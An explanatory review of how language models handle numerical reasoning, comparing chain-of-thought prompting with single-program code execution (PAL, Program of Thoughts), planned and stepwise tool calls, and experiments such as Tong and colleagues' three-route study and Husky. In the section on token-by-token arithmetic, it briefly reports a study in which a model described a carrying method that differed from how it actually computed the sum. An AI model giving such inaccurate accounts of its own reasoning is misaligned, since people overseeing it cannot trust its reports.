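# Stepwise tool execution and chain-of-thought prompting for numerical reasoning in language models: when each helps

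## Four ways for a language model to work out a number

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a numerical question, it can write out its reasoning and finish with an answer. It can also pass some of the work to a tool, most often an interpreter, which runs code in a language such as Python and returns the output. Researchers have compared the two approaches since 2022, at first on school word problems and later on competition mathematics. An interpreter almost never makes an arithmetic mistake, but a model can go wrong before there is any arithmetic to do, and its developers may have trained it to write solutions in one style and not the other. The gain from tools therefore varies a good deal between experiments, and its cause is often harder to determine than its size.

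### Arithmetic one token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. This process doesn't include a calculator, and researchers only partly understand how models do arithmetic without one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

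Addition is also harder for a model because it writes the leftmost digit first, while carries move from right to left. To begin the answer to 147 + 255 with a 4, it must already have worked out that 7 + 5 produces a carry and that this carry raises the middle column from 9 to 10. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied two models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that write one digit per token. Both behaved as if they looked only one column ahead to predict a carry. That is enough unless the next column sums to 9, when the carry depends on columns further right and the prediction is right only half the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculated from this that the models would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and measured 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column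 sums as equally likely. With random digits, a column sums to 9 one time in ten, which would lower the predicted accuracy to 95%, still close to both measured results.

In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. Longer sums are harder. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of error explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's: misaligning the two numbers, and mishandling a carry where a column sums to 9 or 10. GPT-5's software splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and the model did better when the length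 was a multiple of three, so some of the errors seem to come from how the digits are grouped before they reach the network.

Newer models still have this problem. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on basic numerical tasks. When the numbers went beyond the usual range of lengths, the share of exact answers fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when small Qwen models got a lower digit wrong in multiplication, the digit usually still had the right parity (odd or even), while errors in the higher digits tended to be carries that were off by one. Such an error can leave an answer that looks plausible.

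### One savings problem, four methods

Suppose an account holds 48,350 and grows by 3.7% a year for six years. The bank then takes a fee of 12% of the gain. The balance before the fee is 48,350 × 1.037⁶ = 60,126.93. The gain is 11,776.93, the fee is 1,413.23, and 58,713.70 remains.

With a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning in ordinary text before the answer, in one pass and without outside tools. Here it might write that the balance is 48,350 × 1.037 = 50,138.95 after one year and 51,994.09 after two, then continue through the sixth year, the gain and the fee. The model generates every figure token by token. If it gets one digit wrong and writes 51,944.09 for the second year, the answer will be about 51 too low even if every later step is correct. Rounding every line to whole cents causes a smaller error, giving 58,713.69, which a strict grader would mark wrong.

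Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the prompting method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. Accuracy on a set of school word problems more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time, while models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains. To test whether extra length alone explained the gain, they also had models write a row of dots before answering, as many as the equation had characters. This was about as accurate as answering straight away, so the content of the steps mattered, at least for those models. Today's reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, don't need such examples.

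In the single-program method, the model writes one program for the whole problem and an interpreter runs it to produce the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, introduced a well-known version. For the savings account the program could be:

```
balance = 48350
for year in range(6):
    balance = balance * 1.037
gain = balance - 48350
fee = 0.12 * gain
print(round(balance - fee, 2))
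```

The interpreter returns 58713.7, with almost no risk of a mistake in the six multiplications, but the program itself can still be wrong. If the model had written `fee = 0.12 * balance`, which charges the fee on everything in the account, the interpreter would have returned 52911.7 without raising an error. That is a formalization error, a mistake in turning the problem into equations, steps or code, and correct execution cannot fix it. The wrong digit in the second year was an execution error, because the model stated the computation correctly but made a mistake in carrying it out.

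In one-pass planning with tools, the model splits the work into separate calls and lists them all before any tool runs, using labels in place of results that do not exist yet. The tools then execute the list in order.

| Step in the plan | Value the tool returns |
|---|---|
| A = 1.037⁶ | 1.243577 |
| B = 48,350 × A | 60,126.93 |
| C = B − 48,350 | 11,776.93 |
| D = 0.12 × C | 1,413.23 |
| E = B − D | 58,713.70 |

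(The table shows rounded values, but the tools pass on the full figures.) Committing to a plan in advance does no harm on a problem like this, where the model can predict every step, but it is a disadvantage when the right next step depends on an earlier result, such as whether an equation has a whole-number solution. The plan also contains no alternative if a tool returns an error message instead of A.

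Stepwise tool execution could use exactly the steps in the table, but the model sets one step, a tool carries it out, and the result returns to the model before it sets the next. Choosing each step in light of earlier results is called iterative planning. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes such a loop for Python, in which the model writes a snippet, the interpreter runs it, and the output is added to the text from which the model continues. If the model types 1.37 instead of 1.037, the interpreter returns a balance of about 319,683, more than six times the deposit, and the model has a chance to notice that this is implausible and go back. With a single program or a fixed plan, it would not have that chance until the end, if at all.

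The loop can also fail if the model doesn't call the tool or miscopies a result into the next step. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it nearly solved long addition, and the remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its output. An early misreading of the problem can also go uncorrected in every later round, because each intermediate result looks reasonable on its own.

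Many papers use "tool-integrated reasoning" as an umbrella term for any method that mixes written reasoning with tool calls whose outputs return to the model. Stepwise execution always qualifies. A single program or a one-pass plan qualifies if the model sees the output and continues from it. Gao and colleagues took the program's output directly as the answer, which puts their experiments just outside the term, although they noted that one could run the code piece by piece and feed the results back. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives a formal version. At each turn the model has the problem, the history so far and a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs code and keeps its variables between calls. The model writes either text or code, and code yields an observation, such as printed output or an error message, that joins the history. Reasoning without tools is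 the special case in which the model can write only text. Usage varies between papers, so a reader has to check what each experiment returned to the model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), for example, sort methods in *Code to Think, Think to Code* by whether a program runs once or text, code and results alternate.

### A simple model of the errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, carrying them out. If each step comes out right with probability p, all n steps come out right with probability pⁿ. Put a factor s in front for the chance that the model sets the problem up correctly, and the result is a rough formula for the whole:

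accuracy = s × pⁿ

With s = 0.9 and eight steps, one fewer than the year-by-year solution to the savings problem takes, accuracy is about 71% when p = 0.97. Raising p to 0.999, as a tool might, increases accuracy to about 89%. A perfect tool would add less than one further point because s caps the total at 90%. The gain is larger with 24 steps, where the same increase in p raises accuracy from 43% to 88%. On this account, tools should help most on long calculations with an obvious set-up, and very little on short problems that are hard to understand.

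The size of s in practice has to be measured, and Wei and colleagues provided early evidence. They read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, reached a wrong answer. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a minor error, such as a calculator mistake, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. Exact arithmetic could therefore have fixed fewer than half of these failures, even in a 2022 model far weaker than current ones.

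The formula pⁿ assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions and then present evidence against them. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and at each turn they named the word whose value the model should add to a running total, so the models had no planning to do. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, except for recent reasoning models.

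*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports something similar for agents, which are models that work through long tasks by calling tools. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so this is weaker evidence for linked errors than the planted mistakes are.

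Other findings point the opposite way. Bie and colleagues found that carry errors within a single long addition occur roughly as if they were independent. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so errors in a long text accumulate more slowly than a fixed rate per token suggests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law, which seems a reasonable way to treat s × pⁿ too.

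The assumption about self-correction is the doubtful one for stepwise tool execution. If a model sees 319,683 and goes back to fix its set-up, s is no longer fixed at the start. Stepwise execution could then do better than a single program, even if both use the same interpreter. It could also do worse if a bad early result leads to errors in later steps. Only experiments that compare the two methods directly can show which happens, since it can't be worked out from the formula.

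### Benchmarks and common settings

Most of those experiments draw on a small group of datasets.

- GSM8K has 8,500 school word problems, written by people, that need a few steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with worked solutions.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose papers have 15 hard questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
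- DeepMind Mathematics consists of questions that a program generates, on school topics such as arithmetic, algebra and calculus.
- MathQA has about 37,000 multiple-choice word problems, each paired with the sequence of operations that solves it.

Some of these benchmarks no longer distinguish between strong models. Ni reports that leading models score above 95% on GSM8K, and in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* two models with tools both score 99.2% on the 2025 AIME. When a model already solves nearly every problem using text alone, adding a tool can barely raise its score, so the lack of a gain is little evidence about whether tools help on harder problems.

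The two main ways to get a model to use a given method are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a larger set of examples, which changes its parameters. It is called task-specific fine-tuning when the examples all show one kind of task in one answer format. Either can be combined with majority voting, which samples many solutions to the same question and keeps the most frequent answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual improvement over a single chain of thought at 10 to 20 percentage points. Voting works because mistakes tend to differ from one sample to the next, as Arbuzov and colleagues stress, while correct solutions agree. It doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every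 time, such as charging the fee on the whole balance.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two methods has to use the same model for both. One of Wei and colleagues' best-known results compared PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and eight examples in the prompt, to a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a separate program to check its answers. PaLM won, but the two systems differed in size and training as well as in method, so the margin doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributed. To measure that contribution, we can compare their runs of one model with and without written reasoning.

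Even when the same model is used for both formats, it may have been trained more on one of them. If a model fine-tuned on thousands of solutions in code scores poorly when answering in text, the score may reflect the training more than any weakness of text. Ideally, the model is fine-tuned equally on both formats with the same problems, or not fine-tuned on either.

The token budget, the amount of text the model may write per problem, also affects accuracy. Ni ran Gemini 3 without tools at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The highest setting used 21 times as many tokens per request. It raised accuracy on unusually long numbers from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it on numbers of ordinary length from 92.5% to 86.4%. If one method writes more than another, an effect this large could easily be mistaken for the effect of a tool. Comparing a vote over 40 samples with a single answer has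 the same problem.

Comparisons need to match the tools themselves, because "with Python" can mean very different amounts of help. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave their interpreter five scientific libraries, one of which solves whole optimization problems once the model has stated them. A pocket calculator can't do that. Tong and colleagues also point out that moving from text to executed code changes both the form in which the model writes its steps and the machinery that carries them out. To separate these effects, they keep the model fixed and the prompts nearly identical, and compare Python running a program with the model simulating the same program in text.

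## Writing code versus running it: PAL and the 2026 three-route experiment

The single-program method dates from November 2022, when two teams published almost the same idea. Gao and colleagues named their version PAL, short for program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) named theirs Program of Thoughts in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both teams used few-shot prompting and ran most of their tests on Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model with about 175 billion parameters.

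A PAL prompt contains a few examples, each with a question and a short Python program that solves it. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as `bagel_cost`, multiplies to get the amount spent and subtracts it from her money. The example leaves out the answer because the model only has to write the program. Given a new question, Codex writes a program in the same style, and the interpreter runs it once.

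Program of Thoughts works in much the same way, but its programs can also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. For example, the model can write an equation with an unknown interest rate and have SymPy solve it. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the program's result is passed back to the model, which picks the closest option.

On GSM8K, PAL raised Codex's accuracy from 65.6% with a chain of thought to 72.0%, and Program of Thoughts raised it from 63.1% to 71.6%. Majority voting over 40 samples cut PAL's lead from 6.4 points to 2.4, so many of Codex's chain-of-thought mistakes were probably random errors that voting could remove. The gains were larger on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where amounts often run into the millions. Program of Thoughts raised accuracy there from 40.4% to 64.5%, even though Chen and colleagues accepted chain-of-thought answers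 that were off by up to 0.1%. A later version of their paper adds results for GPT-4, whose accuracy rose with programs from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

The mistakes that remained were mostly formalization errors. Chen and colleagues read 198 answers marked wrong on another financial dataset, TAT-QA. In 47% of them, the program gave a variable the wrong value, for instance by taking a figure from the wrong place in a table. In 33%, the logic was wrong, and 15% had both faults. The other 5% were actually correct.

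### Larger numbers: GSM-Hard

Half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the arithmetic is easy. To make it harder without changing the reasoning, Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL's fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. (These figures come from the paper's main results table; its text gives 20.1% and 61.5% for GSM-Hard.) Program of Thoughts scored 61.8% on GSM-Hard.

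Two checks suggest that arithmetic caused most of the fall. Gao and colleagues compared what Codex wrote for 25 questions before and after the change, and the reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them. They also put larger numbers into the prompt's examples, which raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

However, the way the researchers built GSM-Hard favors programs. Changing the numbers meant they needed new reference answers for 1,319 questions. Where PAL had solved the original question, they put the larger number into PAL's program and used its output as the reference answer. For most of the rest, they sampled programs until one gave the original answer, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. They checked 25 of the programs and found no mistakes. But if a program reached the original answer by luck, its error carried over into the new reference answer, and a correct solution in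 text would count as wrong.

Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. Following the question literally gives −46,593,607, and a model that pointed out the contradiction would get no credit. PAL's fall of 11 points can't come from bad arithmetic, so the larger numbers must have affected some of the programs or reference answers. The gap of 38 points still makes it very likely that programs helped a great deal, but its exact size is doubtful.

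### Arithmetic in text since 2025

Codex dates from 2021, and newer models are much better at arithmetic in text if they can write enough text. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models were told not to use tools, and only exact matches counted as correct.

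| GPT-5 without tools | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning | Tokens per problem at maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 28,086 |

An interpreter does any of these in a tiny fraction of a second. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't verify that the companies' models followed the instruction, so they treat the results as upper bounds. Extra reasoning also helped some models much less than it helped GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiplication score rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%, with nearly 12,000 tokens per problem.

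Models need far less help with short numbers. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50% up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four, and every model failed at 15.

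Ni's August 2026 tests, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got half or fewer of their answers exactly right on unusually long numbers, also included word problems. These came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates new versions of GSM8K questions by changing details such as the numbers. GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.7%, and Gemini 3 solved 26.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 78.2% at its highest. At that lowest setting, Gemini 3 had been the best of the three models at isolated calculations with numbers of ordinary length, so a model that calculates well doesn't necessarily solve word problems well.

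Some of these scores probably reflect more than numeracy. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose to 85.5% when the questions had an extra clause, which should make them harder. The model may have lost some points on the simpler version because of how it presented its answers.

A GSM-Hard question typically combines one long number with several small ones, which is much easier than multiplying two 15-digit numbers. The 2022 gap would therefore probably be much smaller for a current model with a reasonable reasoning budget. For long calculations, running code remains cheaper and more reliable, and Ni recommends it wherever numerical mistakes would have serious consequences.

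### Two changes at once

In PAL, the model writes Python instead of prose, and an interpreter does the arithmetic. Either change could raise accuracy. Writing code might help a model reason, since the model has to name and define each quantity before using it. If so, some of the benefit would remain without an interpreter.

The 2022 papers contain evidence that the way a program is written affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced descriptive variable names with letters such as `a` and `b`, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. When they asked Codex for a single equation with no intermediate steps, it fell to 45.8%. Gao and colleagues got a similar result, 47.8%, with programs written on one line. The interpreter was equally exact in every case, so the losses came from what the model wrote. On text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that was weak at coding, PAL scored 8.6%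 and chain of thought scored 26.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the reasoning in prose and using a calculator to correct the equations in it. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, about a quarter of the gain from full programs. They attribute the small gain to the calculator step, which followed rigid rules and missed many of the calculations, though it could also mean that arithmetic slips were a minor problem on GSM8K.

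Gao and colleagues came closest to separating the two changes. They had Codex write a program and then state its output without an interpreter. It scored 23.2%, compared with 72.0% for PAL, and only 3.5 points above answering with no reasoning. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the interpreter. But their examples put the answer directly after the program, so Codex learned to go straight from the last line of code to the result. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes down each intermediate value, scored 65.6%. The test therefore removed the written intermediate values as well as the interpreter.

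### Three routes through the same problem

Tong and colleagues presented a better-controlled version of this test at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They compared three routes to an answer:

1. The model reasons in text, and the prompt forbids code.
2. The model writes a Python program, then works through it in text and gives the answer it thinks the program would return.
3. Python runs the program from route 2.

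The model does the calculating in both routes 1 and 2, so a difference between them would come from writing code instead of prose. Routes 2 and 3 use identical programs and differ only in what runs them. Unlike Codex in 2022, the models on route 2 could write out their intermediate steps.

The 40 tasks include long arithmetic, sorting, searching, finding shortest paths through networks, and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the answers to smaller subproblems. Some are NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities (the traveling salesman problem). No known method solves these quickly in every case. The researchers could vary the difficulty of most tasks, for instance by adding digits. They created 1,113 problem instances and ran each one three times on six models: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini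 2.5 Flash. This gave 20,034 comparisons across the three routes.

Tong and colleagues report these overall accuracies:

| Route | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 17.21% |
| Code that the model simulates | 17.37% |
| Code that Python runs | 48.84% |

For these models and tasks, writing code without running it made almost no difference on average. Text and simulated code differed by 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the code added 31.47 points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71). All six models gained from execution, by 23 to 37 points each, and the advantage grew as the problems became harder.

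### Where the 31 points come from

Tong and colleagues split this gain into two parts. Suppose a model has written a program for some problem, and let C be the event that the program returns the correct answer when Python runs it. Pr(C) is the probability of that event, and Pr(not C) is the probability that the program returns something else or fails to finish. The derivation needs two more quantities:

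- e_C is the probability that the model's simulation gives a wrong answer when C holds, so that a good program goes to waste.
- r is the probability that the simulation gives the correct answer when C does not hold, so that the model recovers from a bad program.

Python gets the answer wrong exactly when C does not hold:

error when running = Pr(not C)

The simulation goes wrong if the program is good and the model traces it badly, or if the program is bad and the model fails to recover:

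error when simulating = Pr(C) × e_C + Pr(not C) × (1 − r)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels Pr(not C) and leaves the gap between the two methods:

gap = Pr(C) × e_C − Pr(not C) × r

Running the code is more accurate than simulating it whenever cases where only Python succeeds outnumber cases where only the simulation does. In the experiment, these were 33.08% and 1.61% of cases, so running the code was ahead by 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 percentage points.

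These figures give both probabilities. Python was right 48.84% of the time, so e_C, the share of working programs whose output the models got wrong, is 33.08 / 48.84, or about 68%. The recovery rate r is 1.61 / 51.16, or about 3%. Tong and colleagues point out that genuine recovery may be even rarer, because a model can ignore its own faulty program and answer from the question. In the formula s × pⁿ, running the code brings p close to 1, so the result depends mainly on s, the chance of setting the problem up correctly.

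That chance was still only about one in two. Among the programs that failed in Python, 70.43% ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. Another 11.55% crashed while running, 9.34% contained syntax errors, and 8.67% ran out of time. These shares leave out programs whose output the grader couldn't read. The mix varied between models. Crashes made up 32% of Mixtral's failures, and timeouts made up 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

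The experiment did not test stepwise tool execution, because Python ran each program once and the model never saw the result. With stepwise execution, an error message or a timeout would show the model that something had gone wrong. In the other 70% of failures, the model would have to detect an incorrect but normal-looking answer without such a signal.

### How much depends on the tasks

The average of 31 points combines very different results. Tong and colleagues group the tasks by how a standard algorithm's running time grows with input size n.

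| Growth of running time | Problems | Text | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (arithmetic) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| log n | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| n | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| n log n | 68 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| n² | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| n² log n and n³ | 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NP-hard | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |

Execution added 39 points over simulation on constant-time arithmetic, 28.5 on the n² group, and 53 on NP-hard tasks. When each group is weighted by its number of problems, the NP-hard tasks account for just over half of the overall gain, arithmetic for a fifth, and the n² group for nearly all the rest. A different mix of tasks could easily have produced an average gain of 10 points or 50.

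The large gain on NP-hard tasks also needs careful interpretation, because Python had access to PuLP, a library that passes optimization problems to a ready-made solver. When a model's program calls the solver, Python can carry out a long search by a method the model never had to write. A model simulating the same program has only the call to the solver, with no steps to follow. Some of the 53 points may therefore come more from the solver than from executing the model's own steps exactly. The gain on arithmetic is cleaner evidence for reliable execution, since those programs need only ordinary Python.

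All three routes scored zero on 106 problems, including sorting and scheduling tasks. Python can sort a list with one short command, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why all six models failed every time. It seems more likely that the grader required a different output from the one the models were trying to produce. These problems lower all three accuracies but contribute nothing to the gaps between them. Without them, executed code would score about 54% and the two text-based routes about 19%.

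### Whether the form of the reasoning matters

Tong and colleagues support the small difference between text and simulated code with a mathematical argument. They treat a piece of written reasoning as a list of numbers with two parts: a core B that determines the answer, and surface details U, such as the choice of words or variable names. They assume that code and text share the same core, and that the surface details of text equal those of code plus some extra random variation. For any linear predictor, the expected squared error is then

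error = error from the core + vᵀΣv

where v is the weight that the predictor gives to each surface detail and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much those details vary. The first term is the same for code and text. The second is at least as large for text because its surface varies more, so code can't do worse.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the two forms share a core. That assumption fails if a program leaves out something useful that a written explanation would contain. The proof also treats language models as linear predictors, which they aren't. Tong and colleagues mention both limits and use the argument mainly to build intuition.

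They also tested the idea by having models translate their programs into prose, then giving a model the question along with either this translation or its original reasoning in text. The main results show no significant difference between the two. An appendix on Claude Haiku 4.5 is less favorable to the translations. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly with no reasoning attached, 55.7% with its original text, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated code, depending on how many examples the translator had seen. In the sample from the main evaluation, the translation scored 4.5 points lower than the original text. Because the translation scored lower in every one of these comparisons, the lack of a significant difference in the main results is weak evidence that the two are equally useful.

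The original text may have an unfair advantage because it can contain values that the model has already worked out, while a translated program may only describe how to find them. The overall comparison of 17.21% and 17.37% is better evidence because it covers six models and far more problems, and its confidence interval is narrow. But it applies only to programs that the model must trace itself. In 2022, removing the variable names or the intermediate steps lowered Codex's score by 11 to 26 points even with an interpreter, so how a model writes its program can still determine whether the program is correct.

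### Stronger models and longer reasoning

The six models in the main experiment are mostly small or old by 2026 standards. Their reasoning budgets also matter. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, a larger budget raised GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 98%, and a similar gain on these tasks would remove much of the gap between simulating code and running it. The 68% error rate in simulation is therefore specific to these models and budgets.

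Tong and colleagues also tested two leading models on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% in text and 54.01% with executed code, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.73% and 77.54%. Both gains are smaller than the average in the main experiment, but each model's two percentages don't cover the same set of problems. The missing cases are presumably those where the model gave no answer the grader could read.

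| Model | Text | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 | 145 of 350 | 175 of 324 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 | 116 of 158 | 107 of 138 |

The simplest check is to count every missing result as a failure. GPT-5.4 has 26 missing results for executed code, and counting them this way would give it 50.0%, still 7 points above text. For Claude Opus 4.6, 212 of the 350 problems have no result for executed code. Counting them all as failures would give 30.6%, well below text, and counting them all as successes would give 91.1%. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from the reported gain of 25 points. The scored problems may also have been the easier ones, so Claude's 73.42% with simulated code, only 4 points below executed code, does not establish that strong models can trace their own programs.

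Missing cases also affect a test of Grok Code Fast 1, a model built for programming. It scored 47.71% both in text and with simulated code, and 55.99% with executed code. The last figure covers only 284 of the 350 problems. If the other 66 count as failures, it drops to 45.4%, below the other two scores.

Training can also make models better at simulating code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes models trained first on step-by-step descriptions of real program runs in ordinary language, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions of a program's output. The models learned to trace their own programs, and used this ability to choose between several solutions to competitive programming problems. A model trained this way could get some of the benefit of an interpreter in text alone, although tracing a loop with thousands of repetitions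 would still take far longer than running it.

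## Husky: step-by-step tools against chain of thought with the same math model

Unlike PAL, Husky returns every result to the model before the model chooses the next step. Kim, Paranjape and colleagues (2024), in *HUSKY*, built it from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and published it in June 2024, so its scores are well below those of current systems. It is now mainly of interest for a side experiment that compared Husky with a chain of thought from DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the model they had fine-tuned to make Husky's math module.

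### How Husky solves a problem

Husky divides the work among several models. The action generator reads the question and the earlier steps, then writes a one-line description of the next step and picks one of four tools to carry it out.

- **Code:** a model fine-tuned from DeepSeekCoder-7B writes a short piece of Python, and an interpreter runs it.
- **Math:** the model fine-tuned from DeepSeekMath works out the step in text.
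- **Search:** a fine-tuned Llama 2 model writes a query for Google.
- **Commonsense:** a general model handles anything else, such as reading a value from a table.

After a code or search call, the general model rewrites the raw output as a sentence. Husky adds the step and its result to the history, and the action generator selects the next action. The loop ends when the action generator finds the final answer in the history, or after ten rounds.

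One of the solutions used to train Husky finds the z-coordinate of the point where x = 4 on the line through (2, 2, 1) and (5, 1, −2). The first step uses Python to find the line's direction, (3, −1, −3). The second uses Python to find how far along the line the point lies, by solving 2 + 3t = 4 to get t = 2/3. The third computes 1 − 3 × 2/3, which gives the answer, −1.

All three of those steps used code. In a math step, the math expert writes what amounts to a short chain of thought, without an interpreter. Husky therefore combines stepwise tool execution with reasoning in text by a second model, and only the code steps guarantee exact arithmetic.

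Even the code steps can lose precision between calls, whereas a single program keeps the full figure throughout. Each piece of code starts afresh, so the model has to copy in any earlier values it needs, and Husky rounds decimal outputs to four places. In the savings problem, the five-step plan began by computing 1.037⁶. Husky would pass this on as 1.2436 instead of 1.243577, and the final balance would be 58,714.69, about 1 too high.

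### Learning from GPT-4's solutions

No training data existed in Husky's format, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate it. They gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and had it solve training questions from ten datasets, naming each step and its tool. Whenever GPT-4 called Python or the search engine, their software ran the call, and GPT-4 restated the output as a sentence before continuing.

The researchers kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer, which left 35,137 out of 51,461. GPT-4 solved 7,436 of 7,500 GSM8K questions and 6,338 of 7,475 MATH questions, so the filter removed 15% of the MATH questions, presumably including many of the hardest. It also kept any solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step. The remaining solutions to both datasets contain only about three actions each, so they trained Husky to divide a problem into a few large steps rather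 than single operations.

Kim and colleagues then split up the solutions to train each part of Husky separately. They used about 110,000 examples of choosing the next step for the action generator, 44,000 pieces of code for the code expert and 30,000 steps worked out in text for the math expert. They made three versions of the action generator, from Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and kept the other parts the same.

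GSM8K and MATH were among the training tasks. DeepMind Mathematics and MathQA were not, so Kim and colleagues call them unseen.

### The weak baseline in the main results

In the main results, tools appear to help a great deal. Husky with the Llama 2 7B action generator scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 28.8% for chain of thought. The scores were 40.9% and 3.1% on MATH, 58.2% and 10.8% on DeepMind Mathematics, and 49.1% and 5.2% on MathQA.

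However, the chain of thought came from Tulu 2 7B, a general chat model that is poor at mathematics. Husky could pass difficult steps to a model made from DeepSeekMath, which was trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The five other agents in the comparison could too, because Kim and colleagues redirected their tool calls to Husky's experts. This made the comparison between agents fairer, but it meant every agent had help that the chain-of-thought baseline didn't have.

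When DeepSeekMath answered the questions by itself in text, it beat all five of those agents on GSM8K, MATH and MathQA. Much of the apparent gain from tools on these datasets therefore came from using a better math model. In support of this, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.9% to 49.3% when Kim and colleagues used a fine-tuned Tulu 2, a weaker model, as the math expert and left the rest of Husky unchanged.

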